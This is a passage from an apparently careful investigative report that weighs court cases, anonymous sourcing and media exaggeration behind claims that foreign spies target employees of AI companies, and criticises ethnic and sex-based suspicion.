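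Reports of honey traps encourage the same habit towards women, especially Asian women. Within a day or so of the "sex warfare" article, people on social media were joking that the wives of technology billionaires must be Chinese spies. TechSpot reprinted some of the jokes under the heading "Mail-order spies", including one about the wife of Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, although nobody had offered any evidence against her. An Asian engineer who introduces herself to a colleague at a conference faces the same assumption, and being friendly doesn't disprove it.

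Sex and ethnicity are very poor guides to who is a spy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 5,000 Chinese women talk to AI engineers at industry events in a year, and that five of them work for an intelligence service. (Both figures are invented, and the second may be much too high.) Anyone who suspects all 5,000 will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Now suppose that three of the five spies tell a false life story, as do 1% of the other women. Engineers who looked for false stories instead would suspect about 53 women, three of them correctly. Behaviour is a much better guide, but most of the people it singles out would still be innocent, which is a reason to report an odd encounter quietly rather than accuse anyone.

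Suspicion of this kind also overlooks some of the people who make approaches. The Saudi official who recruited Abouammo at Twitter was a man who gave him a watch, and Charles Chen was a man who approached women. Some companies have nevertheless discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, according to IANS. That policy would not have protected Jensen Huang, who was married. It would also penalise men for being unmarried, and California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, forbids employers to discriminate by sex or marital status.

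## What have criminal cases established?

No public criminal case appears to have proved that a foreign intelligence service approached an employee of a frontier AI company. A jury found that a Google engineer stole the company's AI secrets, and prosecutors have accused other people of theft, secret recording and stalking. Court records mostly describe what the defendant did, and none of the charges below requires prosecutors to show who contacted whom first.

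| Defendant | Conduct | Charges | Stage reached | Did an intelligence service make the first move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Copied secrets about AI chips and data centres while building a business in China | Trade-secret theft and economic espionage | Convicted of theft and appealing; acquitted of espionage by the judge | Nothing at trial suggested it |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room | One count of intercepting communications | Pleaded not guilty | Not shown; prosecutors allege Saudi contacts but have not charged him as an agent |
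| Samaneh Ghandali and two relatives | Allegedly took processor secrets, some of which reached Iran | Trade-secret theft and obstruction | Indicted in February 2026 | Not part of the charges |
| A Russian accused over Palantir staff | Alleged stalking | Stalking | Charged | Not something the charge requires |

### Linwei Ding and the Chinese start-ups

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that let thousands of AI chips operate as one supercomputer. The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, reconstructed his contacts with Chinese companies, largely from messages shown at his trial. In August 2020 he began exchanging WeChat messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. The conversation lapsed until May 2021, when Ding sent Li his CV. Li then put him in touch with six companies, with little success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience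 developing graphics chips. Another company worried that people used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt to working elsewhere.

These rejections are good evidence that Li was an ordinary recruiter, because an intelligence service that wanted Google's secrets would be very unlikely to reject an engineer for knowing Google's systems too well.

In April 2022 Li passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that had recently received money from the payments company Ant Group. Ding and Yuan spoke in May. That month Ding turned 129 files of work notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He uploaded more in each of the next two months, nearly 600 documents in all. In June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted but stayed at Google.

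By spring 2023 Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates them and a custom network card, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone. His lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). But prosecutors did allege that a product video he shared with investors showed him explaining technology that Google had built.

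In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a screenshot mentioning Moma, Google's internal network, and asked whether Ding would tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Yuan ran a real company with known investors and wanted something to sell. But an intelligence officer could easily have asked the same question, and an engineer who received it from a stranger could not have told from the wording which kind of person had sent it.

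Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan, that October. Chinese state bodies became prominent only then, and in the messages Ding was usually the one seeking their business. He told the head of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains start-up founders, that the state-owned Lingang Group would co-invest 10 million yuan on certain conditions. He met officials in Chongqing and listed a state-owned supercomputing company among his prospective customers. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. The FBI has warned that such programmes encourage people to steal technology, but applying to one is quite different from being approached by a spy.

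### Why the espionage verdict did not last

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, after deliberating for less than three hours. The U.S. Department of Justice said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two organisations controlled by the Chinese government, by helping with a supercomputer and developing chips. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI official, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

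Even that verdict did not establish that foreign intelligence had approached Ding. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge, Vince Chhabria, replied that the law did not require sponsorship or coordination, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. At that stage, Chhabria doubted one version of their argument, that Ding had wanted to advance China's national AI goals. He thought Ding more likely wanted to benefit himself through an opportunity China was offering.

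After the trial, the dispute was mainly about timing. Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the main evidence of his plans to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. But Chhabria said they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

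On 29 June the judge refused to grant a new trial and left the question of the Chinese government for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction that Rozhavsky had called a first, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

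Chhabria wrote in the ruling that the trial had produced no sign of government ties among the people Ding worked with in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He thought Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Prosecutors could have held classified evidence that they did not use. But seven counts depended on a connection to the Chinese state, so they had every reason to present any evidence they could safely disclose that a Chinese intelligence officer was involved. That they presented none is fairly strong evidence that they had none, or at least none they could use.

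Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is only weak evidence against an intelligence service's involvement, since services also recruit disorganised people.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000.

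The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network on 19 October, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment vehicles. The department imposed them under a law against significant trade-secret theft, so they do not imply that any of the five was working for Chinese intelligence. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of economic espionage two months after the judge threw out those convictions.

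### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, was an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors say security cameras filmed him planting a recording device in an executive conference room at the San Francisco headquarters on 5 October 2026. The FBI arrested him four days later. KQED reports these details in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Despite the word "spy" in the headline, his only charge is one count of intercepting communications, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

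Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), including at least one of a conversation involving foreign government representatives and many of discussions that may contain trade secrets. Investigators also reported finding AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If prosecutors prove this, it will be hard to explain the recordings as a moment of curiosity. But the transcripts don't show who was meant to read them. An employee might record executives to help a foreign government, a rival company or a future start-up, or for use in a dispute at work, and prosecutors can prove illegal interception without proving the motive.

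The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors told the court in October that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, as reported in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November they added that the two had discussed AI projects in the kingdom over WhatsApp, and that Alfozan had also been in touch with the communications ministry. They said that in May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that Alfozan answered "100", presumably meaning he fully agreed.

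That exchange reads most naturally as an invitation to come home and work. Governments often try to win back engineers who have left, and Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI. It could also be the start of an effort to cultivate Alfozan, just as a Saudi royal aide's cultivation of Abouammo at Twitter began with ordinary business. The published accounts do not say who wrote first, or that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for a recording. They also do not make clear whether Alfozan began recording before or after these conversations. A request followed by the first recording would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

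Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October. The Saudi government had offered to pay what Tse called a "possibly limitless" share of his bail and had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his wife and child. His lawyers had offered his own assets and the backing of the Saudi consulate, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026).

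This help is a reason to worry that he might flee, but poor evidence that he was working for Saudi Arabia, because the kingdom has also helped citizens accused of crimes unrelated to intelligence. In 2017, for example, a Saudi student in Oregon disappeared before his trial over a fatal hit-and-run, after the Saudi consulate had put up $100,000 towards his bail.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's report, quotes both filings. The next day prosecutors moved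 to revoke the bond, and a hearing was scheduled for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer said he was complying with the terms of his release and would not flee.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. A recording can contain trade secrets without showing that the person who made it meant to use or share them. The defence's word "new" also does not exclude whatever prosecutors already had in October. Even so, the reported reply did not deny the admission, and prosecutors had already had about six weeks since the arrest to find evidence that Alfozan was acting for Saudi Arabia. This is evidence in his favour, but only slight evidence, because such charges can take far longer. Prosecutors first accused Ding of economic espionage 11 months after his original indictment.

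### The Ghandali and Palantir cases

In February 2026 prosecutors announced an indictment charging Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi at another technology company. Prosecutors allege that the three stole secrets about processor security and cryptography, partly by photographing computer screens, and that some of the material was later viewed in Iran. The accusations remain unproven.

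Prosecutors did not charge the three with economic espionage or with acting for the Iranian government. People can take files on a visit to relatives for their own careers or because somebody there has asked for them, and the location of the files does not show which. The secrets concerned processors for mobile devices rather than the training of AI models, so the case would be weak evidence about how targets are selected even if prosecutors later proved that Iran was involved.

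The case of the Russian charged with stalking Palantir employees is further still from the subject. Palantir makes data-analysis software for armies, police forces and companies, and is not a frontier AI company in the sense used here. Following people can be part of an intelligence operation, but a stalking charge concerns the fear or distress someone causes, regardless of whether anyone sent them. The charge would fit intimidation or a personal obsession better than recruitment, because someone trying to recruit an engineer would normally want the engineer to feel at ease. The defendant's nationality does not establish a connection to the Russian state.

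### Why approaches seldom reach court

An approach is often legal. A foreign intelligence officer may take an engineer to lunch, praise her work and pay her to write about the chip market, and prosecutors may have nothing to charge until he asks for a secret. US law covers attempts and conspiracies to steal trade secrets, but American police can't arrest an officer who is writing from Nanjing, and an engineer who refuses to help him has committed no crime.

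Approaches sometimes lead to convictions when the recruiters are where police can arrest them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents* (2026) announced one such case on 30 October. Liren Lai and Yuance Chen, whom the department linked to China's intelligence service, had pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to 30 months in prison. The case involved attempts to recruit American military personnel, a $10,000 cash drop in January 2022 and plans for another payment of about $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). Both men were in the United States when the FBI arrested them, and investigators had payments to trace. The people they targeted were in the armed forces, not at AI companies.

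An older case is closer to the subject of this report because the target was a company engineer. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an employee of GE Aviation, which makes aircraft engines, to give a talk. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, had arranged the invitation and met the engineer under a false name. When Xu later asked for technical information, the engineer was already cooperating with the FBI. Xu travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet the engineer, and Belgian police arrested Xu. An Ohio jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

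Xu's case would pass all four tests if it had involved AI models instead of aircraft engines. But the prosecution depended on the target agreeing to keep talking under the FBI's guidance and on Xu traveling to a country that would extradite him. If either had been missing, the target might have remembered the invitation only as something odd.

Theft is easier to prosecute because it leaves records at the company. A Google employee testified at Ding's trial that one of the company's security systems logs about six million uploads and downloads a day. Google was still slow to catch him. He pasted text into a notes app, which removed markers that Google's software used to flag confidential material. In early December 2023, Google noticed 66 uploaded files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China and had asked his intern to swipe his badge at the office. He signed a statement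 that he had deleted Google's files, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered the rest of the theft only after someone outside the company told it about a presentation he had given in Beijing.

If such a system can miss 14,000 pages, it has little chance of catching an engineer who describes a training method over dinner. Someone whom a foreign service recruited for what they remember is therefore much less likely to appear in a criminal case than someone who took files.

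The choice of charge can also hide an intelligence service's role. Prosecutors can use Google's logs to prove that Ding copied files, and they may be able to use video to prove that Alfozan planted a recorder. Proving that a foreign officer directed either man might require an intercepted message. If the message is classified, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary in its place. But if the judge decides that the defence needs more than the government will release, prosecutors may have to drop the charge. They might therefore prefer a simple theft charge, even though it carries up to 10 years in prison and economic espionage carries up to 15.

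A theft charge can therefore be brought in a case that began with an approach, but the charge alone doesn't show that one occurred. In the Ding prosecution, the government suspected a connection to the Chinese state and charged it openly, but the evidence at trial was insufficient.

### Cases where the suspicion was wrong or unproven

Prosecutors have also accused people and companies of serving China, or implied it, and then failed to prove their case. Many of the best-known failures came from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to fight economic espionage and technology theft. Some of its defendants were scientists accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions rather than theft.

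One was Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors argued that he had defrauded NASA by not disclosing his work with a Chinese university, which could have made him ineligible for its funding. The jury deadlocked in 2021, and the judge then acquitted him. Another was Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the FBI arrested in January 2021 over omissions from a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The department treated such concealment as part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, according to the American Institute of Physics. Critics said it was prosecuting people with no bad intent for, at worst, minor administrative failings.

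These two cases relied on undisclosed ties instead of evidence of spying. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who once taught in Beijing and forgot to mention it on a form could become a suspect. A security team may have good reason to ask about the omission, but the omission would not show that Chinese intelligence had contacted the researcher.

In 2018, prosecutors indicted the state-owned Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua for economic espionage and conspiracy. Because the state owned the company, they did not face the problem that later defeated the espionage counts against Ding. But Judge Maxine Chesney, who tried the case without a jury, acquitted the company, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Her one-page order did not explain why. The acquittal shows that prosecutors must still prove the crime when the defendant is state-owned, but it does not prove that no one took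 any secrets.

On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department also abandoned its 15-year-old case against another Chinese state-owned company, Pangang Group, and three of its subsidiaries. It cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The prosecution began before the China Initiative, so the initiative's methods alone cannot explain the difficulty of proving economic espionage.

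The Justice Department convicted Xu while the initiative was running, so the initiative's record is not a reason to dismiss every such accusation. Xu had used a false name and asked a particular engineer for particular information. In Hu's case, prosecutors relied on ties he had not disclosed and an inference about what those ties meant. Alfozan's messages to a Saudi royal are also evidence of ties, and so far prosecutors have used them mainly to argue that he might flee.

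## How much of the record rests on anonymous sources, vendors and advocates?

Most of the general claims that spies are targeting AI staff began with unnamed people, companies that sell security, or people campaigning for tighter controls. As far as anyone can tell, none began with someone who had seen a foreign service approach an employee of a frontier AI company. The original sources had usually seen something else, such as a new screening rule or a careless colleague, and inferred that spies were targeting staff.

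| Claim | First known source | Did the source report seeing an approach? | What the source stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI screen staff more tightly for fear of spies | Unnamed people working with the companies, 2024 | No, only the screening | Unclear while they stay unnamed |
| Start-ups should vet staff because spies target technology firms | The investor Sequoia, responding to others' warnings, 2024 | No | Safer investments, and perhaps goodwill in Washington |
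| AI labs' work is "stolen on a routine basis" | Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, 2024 | No, but he had spoken to lab insiders | Government work and influence on policy |
| OpenAI did too little to stop foreign theft | Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, 2023 | No, but he knew its security from inside | Little at the time |
| OpenAI is "completely penetrated" | Josh Steinman, a former White House official, 2025 | No | Customers for his security company |
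| China and Russia use seduction against technology workers | James Mulvenon and unnamed former officials, 2025 | Mulvenon received odd messages himself, but he does not build AI | Clients for risk advice |
| Fake recruiters approach "mid-level AI researchers" | Unknown, since Everhem's article names nobody | Unknown | Unknown |

### Investors, vendors and former officials

On 19 June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were screening staff and applicants more closely because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised employees to get at their data. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* attributes this to people working directly with the companies. Such people could easily have observed the new checks, but either they or the companies were inferring what foreign governments intended, and PYMNTS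 mentions no incident behind that inference. The sources could also include contractors who carry out the checks, who would have a commercial reason to call them necessary.

After hearing warnings that intelligence agencies were interested in American technology firms, the venture capital firm Sequoia encouraged some of the companies it invests in to vet their staff more thoroughly. Its advice shows that it believed the warnings but adds no evidence for them. Vishakha Saxena, who summarised the report for Asia Financial, noted that US lawmakers had questioned Sequoia the year before about its investments in Chinese technology. A firm in that position benefits from being seen to take Chinese espionage seriously. It would also lose money if a rival got hold of a start-up's secrets, so the advice may have been entirely sincere.

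The newspaper also described Strider Technologies, a Utah company that sells staff screening. Its software collects data on how foreign agencies target companies, including Chinese "talent plans" that offer scientists and engineers high pay, and flags people who may need further checks. An employer can then look into a flagged employee's relatives, foreign finances and travel, according to Calcalist's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates*. The software detects a connection between a person and a country or recruitment programme, and the risk is inferred from that connection. Strider also sells the further screening it recommends. A flag alone does not show whether a foreign service has contacted the employee.

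One unnamed security analyst told the Financial Times that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could make someone vulnerable to exploitation. That may be true of an engineer whose parents live under a government that could threaten them. But many people at AI companies have such ties. The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in *spy mania*, on jasmi.news, that AI labs have entire teams without a US passport. Like ethnicity, these ties are therefore a poor guide to whom a foreign service has contacted.

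Two people spoke to the newspaper by name. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, called Chinese spying on American technology companies "a huge problem", particularly for those making large language models, business software and weapons. H.R. McMaster, who had been advising technology companies and investment firms on foreign espionage since leaving the White House, said the threat from Chinese intelligence was "absolutely real". He may have heard of cases from clients, but PYMNTS quotes neither man describing a case. McMaster also testified at the congressional hearing of July 2026, so his warnings there and in the newspaper come from one expert.

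Steinman made the boldest claim with the least support. In a 2025 podcast interview, Steinman, who worked at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, said he would bet that OpenAI was "completely penetrated by multiple intelligence agencies" and had been for a while. The remark spread through Zero Hedge's *Ex-Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI 'Completely Penetrated' By Multiple Spy Agencies*. The episode's page, Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Galvanick CEO Josh Steinman*, describes him as head of a company that builds security tools for industrial infrastructure and AI systems.

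Steinman's bet is not very informative because he is not quoted giving odds or naming an event that would settle it. "Penetrated" could also mean that hackers were in the network, that an employee was working for a foreign service, or both, and only recruiting an employee would involve an intelligence approach. He may simply have reasoned that such a valuable company must have attracted spies, much as Frank Cilluffo later did before Congress. He recommended that companies be careful about whom they hire and where they place them, which is sensible advice whether or not the company was penetrated.

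Zero Hedge's article presented his remark alongside real events that do little to support it. One was Volt Typhoon, a series of cyberattacks on American infrastructure that did not involve recruiting AI staff. Another was the 2023 breach at OpenAI, whose executives believed the hacker was a private individual.

### Insiders, named and unnamed

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies on AI, had better access to the labs. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, looked into the labs' security in coordination with the State Department and met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the founders would not say which lab had which problem, in order to protect these insiders.

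Some of what the insiders described is mundane and easy to believe, such as colleagues working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks or running experiments on them without proper supervision. In a more striking story, a security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The official said this to an AI worker, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone, and Edouard Harris relayed it to the newspaper. Any of them could have left out a qualification. If the story is accurate, the official reasoned badly, because a thief need not release what he steals. The story still does not show that anyone stole anything.

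Edouard Harris then went much further, saying that what American developers build is "just being stolen on a routine basis". The newspaper gives no example of such a theft. He was arguing against people who say that security would slow the United States down and let China catch up. His argument depends on the theft being routine, because if China is already taking everything, the United States has no lead to protect by neglecting security. Lax security makes theft easier but also harder to notice, so the labs he criticised would be poor places to look for proof either way.

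The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the views of the US government and was "just one of many sources" it might consult. The newspaper called the brothers "U.S. government-backed researchers", which might suggest that the government shared their view.

Gladstone published a second report in 2025, on superintelligence, which also drew on unnamed insiders. The brothers also discussed espionage and AI on episode *#2311* of The Joe Rogan Experience. The second report could contain new incidents, but it is less useful as corroboration of the first because the same two people interviewed staff from a small group of companies and already held a firm view of what they would find.

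Aschenbrenner raised his concerns under his own name. After the 2023 breach, he sent OpenAI's board a memo saying that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). He could observe the company's security himself, but he inferred what a foreign government would do about it, and he recommended stronger protection. A memo like this is more likely to annoy an employer than to advance a career, which is a reason to think he was sincere.

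OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and he linked the dismissal to his warnings. OpenAI denied any connection with the memo, and The Information reported that the company had dismissed him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Even if he is right about the reason, the firing would be evidence of how OpenAI treated a critic and wouldn't establish whether any spy had contacted its staff.

That June he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In one scenario, as summarised by Sun, the Chinese Communist Party steals model weights and algorithms and uses them for weapons and surveillance. The scenario is a forecast, and he recommended that companies and the government lock down the labs before it came true. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he gained from a large readership. But his investments would pay off if AI became very powerful, whether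 or not anyone spied on the companies building it, so his conflict of interest is smaller than Strider's or Steinman's.

Aschenbrenner's warning became more specific as others repeated it. Morris described a memo about "foreign governmental adversaries", and Sun's newsletter later referred to "Chinese spies". The change is understandable because Aschenbrenner does worry about China in particular, but someone who read only the later version might assume he had caught a spy.

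### How to weigh an unnamed source

The number of interviews behind an article is a better measure of the reporters' effort than of the support for any single claim. For its December 2026 investigation, The New York Times conducted more than 20 interviews with company staff, security specialists and people who had worked in law enforcement, and drew on court records, according to IANS. Those interviews could support its general finding that the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. But the story of the woman who approached a Google engineer at a gym came from the engineer and one other person, and nobody else is reported to have known anything about her.

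Several sources are stronger evidence than one only if they learned about the event separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is three times as likely to tell a reporter about an approach if it happened as if it did not. Three independent sources would multiply the odds that it happened by 27. Three colleagues who all heard about it from the same security officer would multiply the odds by only about 3, because they would all be repeating one account.

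Whether sources have direct knowledge matters as much as how many there are, and a source may have direct knowledge of only part of a story. The Google engineer knew what the woman had said to him, but relied on what someone told him later about whom she worked for. A reporter can separate the two by asking each source how they know what they claim.

Documents let readers check a story without trusting the reporter's sources, and they often limit what the reporter can claim. The court records in Abdulrahman Alfozan's case confirm the charge against him. In them, prosecutors also say that what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files "remains under investigation". An article based only on unnamed officials might have left that out.

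The reliability of a claim also depends on whether anyone was in a position to deny it. The December investigation included a reply from a White House official about the administration's record on technology theft. Gladstone named no lab, so OpenAI could not have said that the laptop in Starbucks belonged to another company's employee. Google DeepMind could only answer in general terms that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply. The woman at the gym has had no chance to answer because the published account does not name her. Leaving her unnamed protects her if she is innocent, but it also prevents people who know her from correcting the story.

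On these standards the December investigation is considerably stronger than the "sex warfare" article of 2025, which depended heavily on one consultant, Mulvenon. Unlike the Google engineer, Mulvenon gave his name, so other reporters can question him. But no court record supported his suspicion about the women who wrote to him, and much of his other evidence concerned Chinese investors. According to Ynetnews, he described a "new Chinese playbook" in which venture capital firms buy into start-ups that have Pentagon money. His company, Pamir, advises clients on this kind of investment risk, so he knows the subject well but also makes money from concern about it.

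A large number of anonymous interviews can also lead a publication to claim too much. The Stanford Review's *Investigation uncovering Chinese academic espionage at Stanford* relied on more than a dozen interviews, most of them anonymous because people feared retaliation from the Chinese Communist Party or from colleagues. The newspaper checked the accounts against one another "where possible" and concluded that it could "confirm" a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign. But accounts from a dozen or so people at one university can't establish who is directing a campaign or how far it extends.

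### How claims grow in retelling

Within weeks, other publications had changed claims from the Financial Times report on screening as they summarised it. Karp had told the newspaper that America's enemies were "ancient cultures fighting for their survival". Calcalist printed almost the same sentence as fact, without mentioning Karp. Xataka On's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* described a recent trend of China "using workers as spies", where the Financial Times had reported companies' fears that this would happen. COINTURK FINANCE, on an undated page that repeats McMaster's warning, concluded that tighter vetting was becoming "a standard practice in Silicon Valley".

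A reader who saw all three pages might think that three publications had each investigated Chinese spying and agreed. Machine-written summaries can make this kind of circular reporting worse. Particle News' *Reports allege sex warfare targeting Silicon Valley as US urges stronger countermeasures* accurately described the 2025 seduction story as "echoed by multiple outlets", but repetition by other outlets does not confirm the story.

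Alfozan's arrest shows how quickly the press can treat a charge as proof of guilt. The Justice Department announced that it had charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Nobody has charged him with spying for a foreign government. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, kept to the announced charge and included the word "alleged". A day later, Sexton (2026) published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, a title that assumes some are, with a web description that began "OpenAI uncovers spy at its office".

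The Korea Daily misspelt his name as "Al-Forjan", gave his age as 30 and dated the filmed installation of the device to September. KQED, which covered the bail dispute in San Francisco, gave his age as 35 and the date as 5 October. The Korea Daily also wrote that US agencies had "classified" the incident as a severe national security threat, although the FBI director it cited had said only that protecting the technology was a top priority. A publication that got the name, age and month wrong may also have been careless with claims that are harder to check, though these errors do not make the rest of its summary false.

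Reports have exaggerated Linwei Ding's case in a similar way. Calcalist wrote in 2024 that he had transferred Google's files to a Chinese company and had "already fled to China" by the time of his indictment. He stood trial in San Francisco, where prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. More than two months after the judge acquitted him of economic espionage, *China’s spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) listed "software engineer at Google" among the jobs that Chinese spies had held, with a link to the announcement of the original verdict. IANS, whose summary of the December investigation is otherwise careful, also reported the jury's espionage verdict without mentioning that the judge had overturned it.

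Almost all of these mistakes make the story more alarming. Writers could produce this pattern without meaning to exaggerate, because arrests and convictions get more coverage than acquittals, and short headlines have little room for "alleged".

### The sceptics' case and the reply to it

In *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, Peter Isackson (2026) criticized the best-known story, the supposed honey trap of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Isackson, whose Fair Observer column sets out to find flaws in dominant media narratives, called the story "unsubstantiated" and argued that it distracted readers from chip smuggling and AI companies' circular financing. He thinks deception by businesses, intelligence agencies and the media makes it nearly impossible for ordinary readers to tell fact from fiction.

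Isackson criticized John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, among others. In *Biggest Honeypot in American History?*, Kiriakou (2026) wrote that US intelligence "believes" the woman is a spy, but he used the subtitle "Nvidia CEO Caught with Chinese Spy". He was advertising his podcast at the time. Isackson's complaint is fair here, since the subtitle presented a reported belief as fact and the woman has not been convicted of anything.

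Munchau (2026), in *Beware the Jensen Huang propaganda*, found "no available evidence, not a shred" that Alice Huang had acted as a spy, and suggested she might only be a corporate fixer. "Available" is an important qualifier because outsiders have no intercept or document to examine. Anonymous officials' accounts of classified findings are still evidence, though weak.

Klippenstein (2026), in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax*, disputed the findings themselves, citing unnamed sources who told him that US intelligence had never concluded she was a spy. He says the agencies had ambiguous raw material, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it more assertively in a memo, and the gist of that memo then reached the press. On the record, Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected the suggestion that the Justice Department had identified her as a possible Chinese asset, saying "Nobody said that".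 Singapore's prime minister said its authorities had investigated her and found no basis for further prosecution.

These statements seriously weaken the October report that officials "had concluded" she was an asset, though members of the Trump administration may want to play down a story that embarrasses the president. Klippenstein's headline goes too far in the other direction, since his own article accepts as plausible that she had some contact with China's Ministry of State Security. Two days after Isackson's column, The New York Times had reported intelligence "said to show" such contact during the relationship (quoted in Dickerson, 2026). Isackson's word "unsubstantiated" doesn't allow for this contact, which would still fall far short of proving that she was working for the ministry.

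Sun's criticism is broader and bears more directly on AI companies. She thinks there probably are Chinese and Russian spies in Silicon Valley, but she also thinks American companies have "competitive economic incentives" to play up the threat. She finds the word "spy" imprecise, because engineers in California constantly take what they know to new employers, and most Chinese cases look to her like attempts to make money. Some experts may be under pressure too. In a survey by Michael Cerny and Rory Truex that she cites, about a quarter of respondents reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish on China. If analysts feel this pressure, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

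Sun also reported on the harm to people wrongly suspected. Her Business Insider feature, *Silicon Valley's new Red Scare*, quotes someone who stopped going to networking events after partygoers speculated about links to the Chinese Communist Party.

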